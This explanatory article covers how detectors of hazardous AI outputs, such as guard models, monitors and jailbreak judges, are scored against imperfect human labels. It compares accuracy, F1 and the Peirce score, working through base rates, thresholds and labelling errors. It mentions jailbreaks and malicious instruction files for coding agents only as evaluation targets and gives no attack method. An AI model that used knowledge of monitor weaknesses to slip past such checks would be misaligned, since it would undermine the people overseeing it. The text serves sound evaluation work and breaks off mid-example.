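# Scoring detectors of rare hazardous AI outputs against imperfect human labels

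## What is being measured when a hazard detector is scored?

A hazard detector is a classifier that reads the output of an AI system and either flags it as dangerous or lets it pass. Developers also call them guard models, safeguards or moderation classifiers. Many are themselves language models that sort text according to a written policy on subjects such as weapons, self-harm or fraud. Some detectors sit between a chatbot and its user and block whatever they flag. Others work as automated judges, reading thousands of answers from another model so that researchers can count how many were dangerous.

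To find out how many mistakes a detector makes, testers usually run it on outputs that human judges have labelled hazardous or safe. They compare its flags with the labels and reduce the comparison to a single number, such as F1, a standard choice in machine learning, or the Peirce score, which comes from the study of tornado forecasts. Both scores are calculated from the same four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), and both become hard to interpret when hazards are rare and the labels contain errors.

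Each output in a detector test either is or isn't a hazard, meaning it is in fact dangerous under the stated definition. The detector either flags it or doesn't, and a human judge either labels it hazardous or doesn't. The test compares flags with labels, but almost everyone who reads the result wants to know how flags compare with actual hazards.

### Who uses the scores

The most obvious use of these scores is to choose a detector. In October 2025 OpenAI released two classifiers whose weights anyone can download. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with four other models by F1. On a moderation dataset from 2022, the larger classifier scores 82.9% and the general-purpose model GPT-5 Thinking scores 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of user queries to an open-source chatbot, GPT-5 Thinking scores higher, with 81.0% against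 79.3%. A company can end up choosing a detector because of gaps this small, and a few per cent of wrong labels could plausibly produce them.

Operators also use scores to set a threshold. Many detectors output a number that roughly indicates how suspicious a text is, and the system blocks texts that score above the threshold. The usual threshold is 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 for two well-known guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, and fell as the threshold rose. For the filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the best F1, 0.971, came at a threshold of 0.60. That paper also warns that the threshold with the best F1 need not be the best one in deployment, where the operator wants few harmful answers to get through and can refuse only a limited number of legitimate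 requests.

The highest-stakes use of a hazard detector is to support a claim that a system is safe. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, for use by developers, firms that build on their models, standards bodies and policymakers. An ensemble of language models judges the chatbots' answers, and people rate a small share of them to check the ensemble. Any error the ensemble makes can therefore affect the grade. Developers also rely on detectors in their own safety arguments. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI release, describes a plan against misuse that relied partly on a monitor, for which OpenAI reported a figure of 84% on one test set. The commentator worried more that determined users would keep finding ways around the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),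 which covers its current flagship, summarises an internal report on safeguards, including monitors. That report informed the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of which are hazardous. It flags 900 of the hazardous outputs and misses 100. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 safe outputs by mistake and passes the remaining 98,010.

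| | Hazard | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 (caught) | 990 (false alarms) | 1,890 |
| **Passed** | 100 (missed) | 98,010 (correct passes) | 98,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Statisticians call this a contingency table, and machine-learning researchers a confusion matrix. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, a study of how to judge forecasts of avalanches and tornadoes, letter the cells *a* and *b* along the top row and *c* and *d* along the bottom. With those letters, four rates describe the example:

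- The base rate is the share of outputs that are hazards, (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Here it is 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%.
- The hit rate is the share of hazards that the detector flags, *a* / (*a* + *c*). Here it is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and true positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the detector flags, *b* / (*b* + *d*). Here it is 990 / 99,000, or 1%.
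- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hazards, *a* / (*a* + *b*). Here it is 900 / 1,890, or about 48%.

The names of these measures are not used consistently. Ebert and Milne note that "hit rate" is also used for plain accuracy, so it helps to check which cells an author has divided by which.

The last two rates differ because they are shares of different groups. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the detector flags, which is 1% here. The other rate is the share of flagged outputs that are safe, which is 52%. It is so high because there are 99 safe outputs for every hazard. As a result, 1% of the safe column (990) outnumbers 90% of the hazard column (900). A reviewer who has to read all 1,890 flagged outputs will notice that more than half are safe.

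The base rate is a property of the traffic. When the mix of outputs changes, the counts in the table change too, even if the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activations, notes that at a fixed false-blocking rate, more harmless traffic means more false blocks. Test sets are a poor guide to the base rate in real traffic because their designers choose how many dangerous items to include. OpenAI built the main safety test in the Astra card around conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

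None of the four rates is enough on its own to judge a detector. If the 84% that OpenAI reported for its ChatGPT agent monitor is a hit rate, it doesn't show how many harmless conversations the monitor also stopped. A rule that flags every output has a hit rate of 100%, but in the example it would have a false-alarm rate of 100% and a precision of 1%.

### Why accuracy fails

A simple way to combine the cells is to compute accuracy, the share of all outputs that the detector classified correctly. The detector flagged 900 hazards and passed 98,010 safe outputs, so it was right on 98,910 of 100,000 outputs, an accuracy of 98.91%.

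A rule that never flags anything is wrong on the 1,000 hazards and right on the 99,000 safe outputs, so its accuracy is 99.00%. This is higher than the detector's accuracy, even though the detector finds nine in ten hazards and the rule finds none.

A detector is more accurate than the silent rule only if more than half of its flags are correct. The detector is right on *a* + *d* outputs and the silent rule on *b* + *d*, so the difference between them is *a* − *b*, the hazards caught minus the false alarms. The detector in the example catches 900 hazards and raises 990 false alarms, so it is right on 90 fewer outputs in 100,000 than the silent rule, giving it an accuracy of 98.91% compared with 99.00%.

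Ebert and Milne retell an early case of what is now called the accuracy paradox. In 1884, John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado predictions. He had predicted a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and he had missed 23 tornadoes. His accuracy was still more than 96% because tornadoes are so rare. Critics soon pointed out that he would have reached 98.2% by predicting no tornado every time.

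Finley nonetheless predicted tornadoes better than chance, which someone who always predicts calm cannot do. If he had made his 100 tornado predictions at random, he could have expected about two to come true, but 28 did. The detector also clearly has skill that its accuracy doesn't show. With a base rate of 1%, someone who flagged 1,890 outputs at random would expect to catch about 19 hazards. The detector caught 900, roughly 48 times as many.

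Accuracy also counts a missed hazard the same as a false alarm, so a developer who tunes a detector for accuracy on rare hazards has a reason to make it flag fewer outputs. Ebert and Milne find that incentive "hugely troubling" where the events are severe, since failing to predict one is usually far worse than predicting one that never happens. Their argument is persuasive for a detector of, say, instructions for a nerve agent.

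So a score means little until it is compared with what a trivial rule would get. Here the detector's accuracy is 98.91%, which is slightly below the trivial rule's 99.00%. But the difference between them, minus 0.09 percentage points, is also misleading because it suggests that the detector is worse than useless, and it isn't. We need a score with a more sensible zero. Forecasters call such a measure a skill score, which compares performance with what chance or a trivial rule would achieve.

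Percent agreement between two judges has the same defect as accuracy, and it is common in work on AI safety. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of language models as mental-health counsellors, two experts independently decided whether each response was harmful. An automated judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of items, depending on whose verdicts served as the reference. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.33 to 0.39, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. *MHSafeEval* describes the result as strong alignment, although those kappas are "fair" on the conventional scale it cites.

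### The columns are human labels

The arithmetic above is correct only if somebody knows which 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs are hazards. In a real evaluation nobody knows this, so the two columns hold human labels instead. Ghosh and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks when they describe what their annotators provide, and OpenAI calls its internal reference labels a "golden set".

Some of the difference between a label and real danger is deliberate. The AILuminate standard defines hazards by policy, and Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. Under its rules for medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, annotators check whether a response gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but ignore whether the advice appears to be true. An answer that gives a dangerously wrong dose with a suitable disclaimer is therefore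 not a hazard under the standard, and an annotator who passes it has made no mistake. No scoring method can determine whether the definition is a good one.

A labelling error occurs when the definition covers an output but the judge fails to see that it does. For example, a definition might include advice likely to send a patient to the wrong treatment. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected patients' questions from an online health platform and had the language model GPT-3 answer them. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix a subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor on the platform said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. The model said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. To someone without medical training,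 the model's answer reads as sensible and even cautious.

Shekar and colleagues tested such impressions using answers from GPT-3. Four physicians sorted the answers into high and low accuracy, and members of the public then rated a selection of these and of doctors' answers without knowing who had written each one. They judged the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time and the doctors' answers valid 81% of the time. The 87% doesn't estimate how often a safety annotator would miss a hazard, because the participants were rating validity rather than looking for hazards, and GPT-3 is an old model. But the result shows that a reader's approval can be nearly useless as a sign that a technical answer is sound.

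Specialists are better placed, but their labels take a long time to produce and they don't always agree. For *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral candidates to judge answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions. Each answer took 1.47 hours on average, before any cross-checking. The raters' agreement on a single overall rating of harm was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.81 when they rated only whether the procedure could be carried out. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on overall harm to differences in how the raters weighed a workable but minor danger against a grave but impractical one, rather than to a lack of expertise.

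In the same study, Li and colleagues altered critical values in harmful answers, such as a temperature or a concentration, so that the procedures would no longer work. Automated judges that gave one overall rating barely changed their scores. If the definition of a hazard requires a workable procedure, the original is a hazard and the altered copy isn't, even though the two look almost identical. A human judge without the relevant training would probably be no better at telling them apart.

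An output can be hazardous or not, flagged or not, and labeled hazardous or not. That makes eight kinds of output, but an evaluation that has only flags and labels sorts them into four cells. Suppose the detector flags a workable recipe for a poison and the judge mistakenly labels it safe. The evaluation counts the correct flag as a false alarm. If the detector instead passes the recipe, the evaluation counts that as a correct pass, and the detector's measured accuracy goes up.

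## What do the Peirce score and F1 each reward?

The Peirce score and F1 can differ widely even when every label is correct. The detector in the example, which catches 900 of 1,000 hazards and raises 990 false alarms, has a Peirce score of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.62. Much of the gap comes from how heavily each score penalises false alarms. With hazards at 1% of outputs, one missed hazard lowers the Peirce score as much as 99 false alarms do, but lowers F1 only as much as about two.

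We assume perfect labels for now and start with Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts, which set off the argument about how to score predictions of rare events.

### Four scores from Finley's table

Finley's forecasts covered 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains, from March to May 1884.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Not predicted** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
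| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) calls the dispute over these figures a signal event in the history of forecast verification. Replies appeared within six months, including Gilbert's *Finley's Tornado Predictions* (September 1884). In Ebert and Milne's reconstruction, Gilbert asked how many correct predictions Finley would have made by luck. For Finley's 100 tornado predictions, the answer is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8. The general formula is (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / *n*, where *n* is the total.

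Finley had 28 hits, 26.2 more than expected by chance. He also made 26.2 more correct predictions of calm than expected by chance, because when the row and column totals are fixed, each extra hit adds one correct prediction of calm. Skill therefore accounts for 52.4 of his correct predictions.

To turn 52.4 into a score, we need something to divide it by. A perfect forecaster would have predicted 51 tornadoes and been right every time. Someone making 51 tornado predictions at random could expect to get 0.9 of them right, so skill would account for 50.1 of the perfect forecaster's hits and for the same number of correct predictions of calm, or 100.1 (before rounding) in all. Dividing 52.4 by 100.1 gives 0.52, which is Finley's Peirce score: the successes he owed to skill, as a share of those a perfect forecaster would have owed to skill. The totals cancel and leave a simple formula:

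Peirce score = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] = *a* / (*a* + *c*) − *b* / (*b* + *d*)

This is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 54.9% − 2.6% for Finley.

Charles Sanders Peirce derived the formula differently in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). He supposed that an infallible prophet had made some of the predictions and a man ignorant of the future the others. If the prophet makes a share *i* of the predictions, and the ignorant man predicts a tornado in a share *q* of his, the hit rate is *i* + (1 − *i*)*q* and the false-alarm rate is (1 − *i*)*q*. The difference between them is *i*. Finley's predictions were as good as if the prophet had made 52% of them and the ignorant man the rest.

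The Heidke score starts from the same 52.4 successes but divides them by 147.4, which is all 2,803 predictions minus the 2,655.6 that Finley could have expected to get right by luck. This gives a score of 0.36. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement between judges, uses the same formula. The Clayton score is the share of tornadoes when Finley predicted one minus the share when he didn't, or 28/100 − 23/2,703 = 0.27. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, simplifies to 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which for Finley is 56/151, or 0.37.

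| Score | Formula | Finley | Example detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peirce** | *a*/(*a*+*c*) − *b*/(*b*+*d*) | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| **F1** | 2*a*/(2*a*+*b*+*c*) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| **Heidke** | 2(*ad*−*bc*)/[(*a*+*b*)(*b*+*d*)+(*a*+*c*)(*c*+*d*)] | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| **Clayton** | *a*/(*a*+*b*) − *c*/(*c*+*d*) | 0.27 | 0.48 |

CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same Peirce and Heidke values for Finley.

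F1 and the Heidke score are almost equal in both columns, although only the Heidke score corrects for chance. When correct passes (*d*) far outnumber all other outcomes, the terms without *d* in the Heidke formula become negligible. Dropping them lets *d* cancel, which leaves the formula for F1.

### F1 has no fixed chance level

Ebert and Milne argue that a score for rare and severe events must meet three requirements, and that only Peirce's score, of those in the forecasting literature, meets all three. One is that the score shows whether a forecaster did better than chance. The Peirce, Heidke and Clayton scores all have *ad* − *bc* in the numerator, which on average is zero for random predictions and positive for predictions better than chance. A forecaster who always predicts no event therefore gets no credit on these scores.

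F1 has no such zero. Suppose a detector flags a share *q* of outputs at random when the base rate is *p*. Its precision will be about *p* and its hit rate about *q*, so its F1 will be about 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). That rises as *q* rises, and it is highest when the detector flags everything:

F1 of flagging everything = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Blocking every output gives an F1 of 0.02 at a base rate of 1%, but 0.67 on a test set where half the outputs are hazardous. An F1 of 0.62, which is respectable for the example detector, would therefore be worse on that test set than blocking everything.

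*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that an uninformative classifier maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, whatever the base rate. The paper gives the example of a system that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If the system loses the features that predict a rare term, and its operators tune each term's threshold for F1, it starts to apply that term frequently. The same could happen to a safety filter that has a separate threshold for each kind of hazard. An uninformative classifier has a Peirce score of zero whether it flags everything or nothing, so tuning for the Peirce score favours neither.

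A security test in *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It compared scanners for malicious "skill files", which are instruction documents that programmers download for AI coding agents. Agents read these files rather than write them, but the scoring is the same. The benchmark contains 1,500 harmless files from public repositories and 150 malicious ones that its makers wrote by hand, so 9.1% are malicious. One scanner, SkillScanner, grades its findings by severity, and the user decides which grade counts as a flag.

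| Scanner and setting | Malicious files flagged (of 150) | Harmless files flagged (of 1,500) | F1 | Peirce | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SkillScanner, info and above** | 123 | 1,297 | 0.157 | −0.045 | −0.037 |
| **SkillScanner, medium and above** | 71 | 261 | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.215 |
| **SkillScanner, high and above** | 10 | 19 | 0.112 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| **SkillScanner with a language model** | 27 | 11 | 0.287 | 0.173 | 0.331 |
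| **ClawVet** | 134 | 756 | 0.258 | 0.389 | 0.225 |
| **SkillGate** | 115 | 17 | 0.817 | 0.758 | 0.803 |

Each score in the Peirce column is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, using the rates that Yang and colleagues report. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how strongly the flags correlate with the facts and is zero at chance level.

At its most sensitive setting, SkillScanner flags 82% of the malicious files and 86% of the harmless ones, so a flagged file is slightly less likely to be malicious than a file picked at random. This setting's F1 is 0.157, while flagging every file would score 0.167. The setting that flags only findings graded high or above does better than guessing, since 10 of its 29 flags are correct in a collection where fewer than one file in ten is malicious. But its F1 is only 0.112, so choosing between the two settings by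 F1 would favor the one that does worse than guessing.

Yang and colleagues call the most sensitive setting degenerate, and they report F1 only so that readers can compare their results with earlier work.

A tester can work around the problem by computing the chance level each time. Ebert and Milne show that F1 exceeds the score expected from randomly flagging the same number of outputs exactly when *ad* is greater than *bc*, but they call having to check this case by case "a significant demerit". The demerit is small for rare hazards, since random flagging then scores close to zero, but it matters much more for test sets to which the designers have added many hazards.

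### Direction of fit, and the case for precision

The next requirement, according to Ebert and Milne, is that a skill score should hold the facts fixed and measure how well the predictions match them. They support this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Forecasters are in the detective's position because they have to fit their predictions to the weather.

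The Peirce score divides by the number of tornadoes and the number of calm occasions. The Clayton score divides instead by the number of predictions of each kind. M. H. Doolittle joked in 1885 that its ideal forecaster is a djinn who can make the weather match the predictions. Doolittle's score was the Peirce score multiplied by the Clayton score, and Ebert and Milne reject it because it includes the Clayton score. The Matthews correlation in the SkillGate table is the square root of Doolittle's score, so their objection applies to it as well.

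They also reject the Heidke score, because its definition of a perfect performance contradicts itself. The formula compares Finley with a forecaster who made no mistakes, but it corrects that forecaster's score for luck as though he had predicted 100 tornadoes, as Finley did, when only 51 occurred. Criminologists use a variant that avoids the contradiction by comparing forecasters only with others who issue the same number of warnings. But the variant has a worse flaw, because it gives a perfect score of 1 to anyone who catches at least one event and raises no false alarms, however many events they miss.

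F1 fails the requirement because it combines recall with precision, and precision divides by the number of flags. Ebert and Milne criticise precision especially strongly and wouldn't use it even to break a tie between two equally skilful forecasts.

That goes too far for hazard detectors. Someone who reviews the 1,890 flagged outputs in the example needs to know that about 48% of them are hazards, because that determines how much attention each flag deserves and how many reviewers the company must hire. The reviewer can't calculate this percentage from the hit rate and false-alarm rate without the base rate. Ebert and Milne could fairly reply that they are measuring the quality of forecasts and not their value to users, a distinction they take from Murphy, but companies usually choose detectors for their value.

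Improving the detector can also raise precision, even when the outputs it is scored on stay the same. Suppose the developer removes half of the 990 false alarms and still catches the same 900 hazards. Precision rises from 48% to 65% and the reviewers' wasted work is halved, but the Peirce score rises only from 0.890 to 0.895.

Precision can't serve as a score on its own because it is too easy to game. A detector that flags only the most blatant of 1,000 hazards has a precision of 100% but misses the other 999. Precision has to appear alongside the hit rate, and F1 is the usual way to combine the two.

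The custom comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. A search engine's correct rejections are all the irrelevant documents it didn't return, and nobody wants to count them. The statistician Ian Jolliffe has defended F1 for cases where *d* is unknown, hard to define, or so large that it dominates other measures. Ebert and Milne answer that *d* is usually known in forecasting. It is usually known in tests of AI systems too, but it can be somewhat arbitrary. If testers score a long chat message by message instead of as a whole, they may add dozens of correct passes without changing the number of hazards or flags, which would lower the false-alarm rate but leave F1 the same.

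### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

Ebert and Milne's last requirement is that a score for severe events should penalise a miss more than a false alarm. They illustrate this with two forecasts, each with 505 correct predictions and six mistakes.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce | Heidke | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast A** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.823 | 0.619 | 0.498 |
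| **Forecast B** | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.498 | 0.619 | 0.823 |

A misses one event and B misses five, so Ebert and Milne think A should score higher. The Peirce score is much higher for A, and the Clayton score is higher for B by the same margin. The Heidke score is the same for both, as is F1, at 0.625. Ebert and Milne therefore list F1 as giving no extra weight to misses.

But A and B faced different weather, with six events in A's record and ten in B's. By the direction-of-fit argument the facts should stay fixed, so a fairer comparison would give B a rival that faced the same ten events. If the rival misses one of them and raises five false alarms, it has nine hits, 496 correct negatives, and the same accuracy as B. The rival, which has fewer misses, now scores higher than B on all three measures: 0.890 against 0.498 on the Peirce score, 0.744 against 0.619 on the Heidke score, and 0.750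 against 0.625 on F1. Ebert and Milne acknowledge this preference for fewer misses in the Heidke score, and prove in an appendix that, for rare events, an extra miss always lowers it by more than an extra false alarm does. They don't extend the point to F1, but it applies there too.

The real difference between the scores is how much more a miss counts. For the Peirce score this is easy to see if we write it as

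Peirce score = 1 − *c* / (*a* + *c*) − *b* / (*b* + *d*)

Each miss lowers the Peirce score by one divided by the number of hazards, and each false alarm lowers it by one divided by the number of safe outputs. In the example, these amounts are 1/1,000 and 1/99,000, so a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. At a base rate of *p*, the ratio is (1 − *p*) / *p*. For Finley's tornado forecasts, the ratio was 54 to 1.

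For F1, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the score itself. Catching one more hazard adds 2 to the numerator of 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) and 1 to the denominator, while removing a false alarm subtracts 1 from the denominator. A miss therefore counts (2 − F1) / F1 times as much as a false alarm. That is 2.2 times at the example's F1 of 0.62 and 9 times at an F1 of 0.2. As F1 approaches 1, the two errors approach equal weight.

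These ratios explain why the two scores rank detectors differently in the SkillGate table. SkillGate leads on every score, but among the other detectors, ClawVet has the highest Peirce score and SkillScanner at its medium setting has the highest F1. ClawVet catches 63 more malicious files than SkillScanner and raises 495 more false alarms, or 7.9 for each extra catch. At this base rate, the Peirce score rises if each extra catch adds fewer than 10 false alarms, while F1, starting from SkillScanner's 0.295, rises only if each adds fewer than 5.8. Yang and colleagues consider ClawVet unusable because it would block about half of all legitimate files.

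Neither ratio depends on how dangerous the hazard is. The Peirce score weights misses by the hazard's rarity, so a rare and trivial breach of policy gets a larger ratio than a common and deadly one. Ebert and Milne praise the score for weighting misses "in a principled way", but they admit that it would become a liability for severe events that are also common. F1's ratio is no better founded, since it changes with the quality of the detector. Testers who know what ratio they want can get closer to it with the Fβ score, a version of F1 with a parameter that adjusts the weight of the hit rate.

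### The threshold that each score favours

Suppose that a detector gives each output a calibrated probability *s* of being a hazard, so that one in twenty of the outputs it rates 5% is a hazard. To maximise the expected Peirce score, it should flag every output for which *s* is above the base rate *p*. In a test of *n* outputs, flagging one more raises the expected hit rate by *s* / (*np*) and the expected false-alarm rate by (1 − *s*) / (*n*(1 − *p*)). The Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so flagging the output raises the expected score whenever *s* is greater than *p*.

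In *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks*, Pujol, Baggio and colleagues (2025) credit this result to Mason (1979), and their own forecasts support it. They trained neural networks to predict whether rainfall in south-eastern France would reach a level it reaches only 5% of the time. With a standard training objective, the Peirce score peaked at a threshold of 0.05 and dropped quickly above that. When they changed the objective to weight errors on heavy rain 19 times as much as errors on ordinary weather, the (1 − *p*) / *p* ratio for a base rate of 5%, the best threshold moved to about 0.5. They accept the extra false alarms because they believe that warning too often harms society much less than warning too seldom.

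F1 leads to a higher threshold. It can be written as 2*a* divided by the number of flags plus the number of hazards. Flagging one more output adds 2*s* to the numerator, on average, and exactly 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if 2*s* is greater than the detector's current F1, so *s* must be greater than half that F1. Lipton and colleagues prove in general that the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the detector can attain. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5.

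If the example detector also flagged 100 outputs that it currently passes, each with a 5% probability of being a hazard, it would catch about five more hazards and raise about 95 more false alarms. The Peirce score would rise from 0.890 to 0.894, and F1 would fall from 0.623 to 0.605. Unless someone has separately decided whether catching five more hazards is worth 95 more false alarms, whether the developer makes the change depends on which score they are tuning.

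Under the F1 rule, the right decision about one output depends on all the others. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If every other item in a large batch has a probability of 0.5, the best attainable F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the item should not be flagged. If 0.1 is instead the highest probability in the batch, the item should be flagged. A threshold tuned for the Peirce score also depends on the other outputs, but only through the base rate.

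Real detectors seldom output calibrated probabilities, which may be why their best thresholds look arbitrary. SkillGate reached its best F1, 0.842, at a confidence threshold of about 0.14, whereas the rule for calibrated scores gives 0.42. The Jev filter's best threshold was 0.60, above the theoretical maximum of 0.5. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that some threshold on an uncalibrated score still gives the best possible F1 if the score ranks items in the same order as their true probabilities. But operators have to find that threshold by trying several on labelled data.

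The choice of score changed the best warning threshold when Ebert and Milne reanalyzed a 2004 study of avalanche forecasting. The study's method looked up past days with similar weather and snow, and predicted an avalanche if enough of those days had had one. On Swiss data, where avalanches occurred 7% of the time, the Peirce score was highest when the rule required two such days, and the Heidke score when it required three. On Scottish data, where avalanches occurred 20% of the time, the best thresholds were three for the Peirce score and five for the Heidke score. At every threshold, at least 70% of the Swiss avalanche warnings were false. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the Peirce score encourages more false warnings than the Heidke score, and that too many may damage public trust. They still consider this tendency a merit because missed avalanches are worse.

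### What a Peirce score is worth

The Peirce score has a direct economic meaning if an operator can put a price on a hazard. Forecasters associate this link with the meteorologist David Richardson. Suppose that acting on an output, by blocking it or having someone review it, costs 1 unit and prevents all harm, and that each hazard that gets through costs *L* units. Without a detector, the operator acts on every output or on none, whichever is cheaper. With a perfect detector, the operator acts only on the 1,000 hazards and pays 1,000 units. With the example detector, the operator pays 1,890 units to act on its flags, plus 100*L* units for the hazards it misses.

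| Loss per hazard (*L*) | Act on nothing | Act on everything | Use the detector | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,090 | −0.09 |
| **10** | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2,890 | 0.79 |
| **100** | 100,000 | 100,000 | 11,890 | 0.89 |
| **1,000** | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 101,890 | −0.02 |

The last column shows how much loss the detector prevents compared with the lower-loss of the two crude policies, as a share of what a perfect detector would prevent. It peaks at 0.89, which equals the Peirce score, when a missed hazard causes 100 times as much loss as acting on an output. A false alarm then adds 1 unit of loss and a miss adds 99 more than a catch, the same 99 to 1 ratio as before.

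At any other value of *L*, the detector is worth less than its Peirce score. With *L* at 2, a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and using the detector leads to 90 units more loss than doing nothing. This matches the accuracy comparison, where the detector was right on 90 fewer outputs than the silent rule. With *L* at 1,000, blocking everything would lead to less loss than relying on the detector at its current threshold, because the 100 hazards it misses already account for as much loss as blocking everything, and its flags add another 1,890 units. An operator facing losses like that would need a lower threshold or a better detector, but couldn't tell this from the Peirce score of 0.89.

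## What happens to the scores as the hazard becomes rarer?

If a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, its Peirce score stays the same however rare the hazard becomes, while its F1 falls towards zero. The example detector has an F1 of 0.94 when half of all outputs are hazards and 0.15 when one in 1,000 is. In practice, the two rates often change with the traffic. If hazards become rarer because the traffic gains obviously harmless outputs, F1 can stay the same while the Peirce score rises. We still assume that every label is correct.

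### One detector at four base rates

Suppose a detector with hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F* checks *n* outputs, and a share *p* of them are hazards. It catches *Hpn* hazards, misses (1 − *H*)*pn*, and raises *F*(1 − *p*)*n* false alarms. Putting these counts into the formulas for precision and F1 makes *n* cancel:

Precision = *H* / [*H* + *F*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

F1 = 2*H* / [1 + *H* + *F*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

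The base rate matters only through (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of safe outputs per hazard. That is 1 at a base rate of 50%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The Peirce score is *H* − *F*, which doesn't contain *p* at all. For the example detector, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100,000 outputs give these results:

| Base rate | Hazards caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Peirce |
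|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| **10%** | 9,000 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| **1%** | 900 | 990 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| **0.1%** | 90 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of hazards caught falls by a factor of 100, but the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all outputs are safe in both. To keep an F1 of 0.94 at a base rate of 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

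An F1 measured on a test set that is half hazards is a poor guide to F1 in deployment. If a tester publishes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, readers can work out F1 for whatever base rate they expect, which they can't do from F1 alone.

Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a measure base-rate independent if it can be calculated from the hit rate and false-alarm rate alone. They argue that forecasters can't control how many events occur, so that number shouldn't affect the assessment of their skill. They also find such measures useful for monitoring performance over time. If hazards rise from 1% to 2% of a company's traffic, the example detector's F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.75, while its Peirce score stays at 0.89. Someone tracking F1 might conclude that the detector had improved.

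### Four automated judges on 596 answers

Researchers usually rely on automated judges to decide whether a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, has worked. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of these judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three annotators had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose chat models that Gao prompted to grade the answers.

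Gao reports each judge's precision, recall, F1 and accuracy, but not its false-alarm rate. For the HarmBench classifier the four figures are 0.835, 0.974, 0.899 and 0.901, and we can calculate the false-alarm rate from them. Let *m* be the number of harmful answers. The classifier caught 0.974*m* and missed 0.026*m*. Since 83.5% of its flags were correct, it raised 0.165/0.835, or about 0.198, false alarms for each catch, or 0.192*m* in total. Its misses and false alarms add up to about 0.218*m*. An accuracy of 0.901 means 59 errors in 596 answers, so *m* is about 270.

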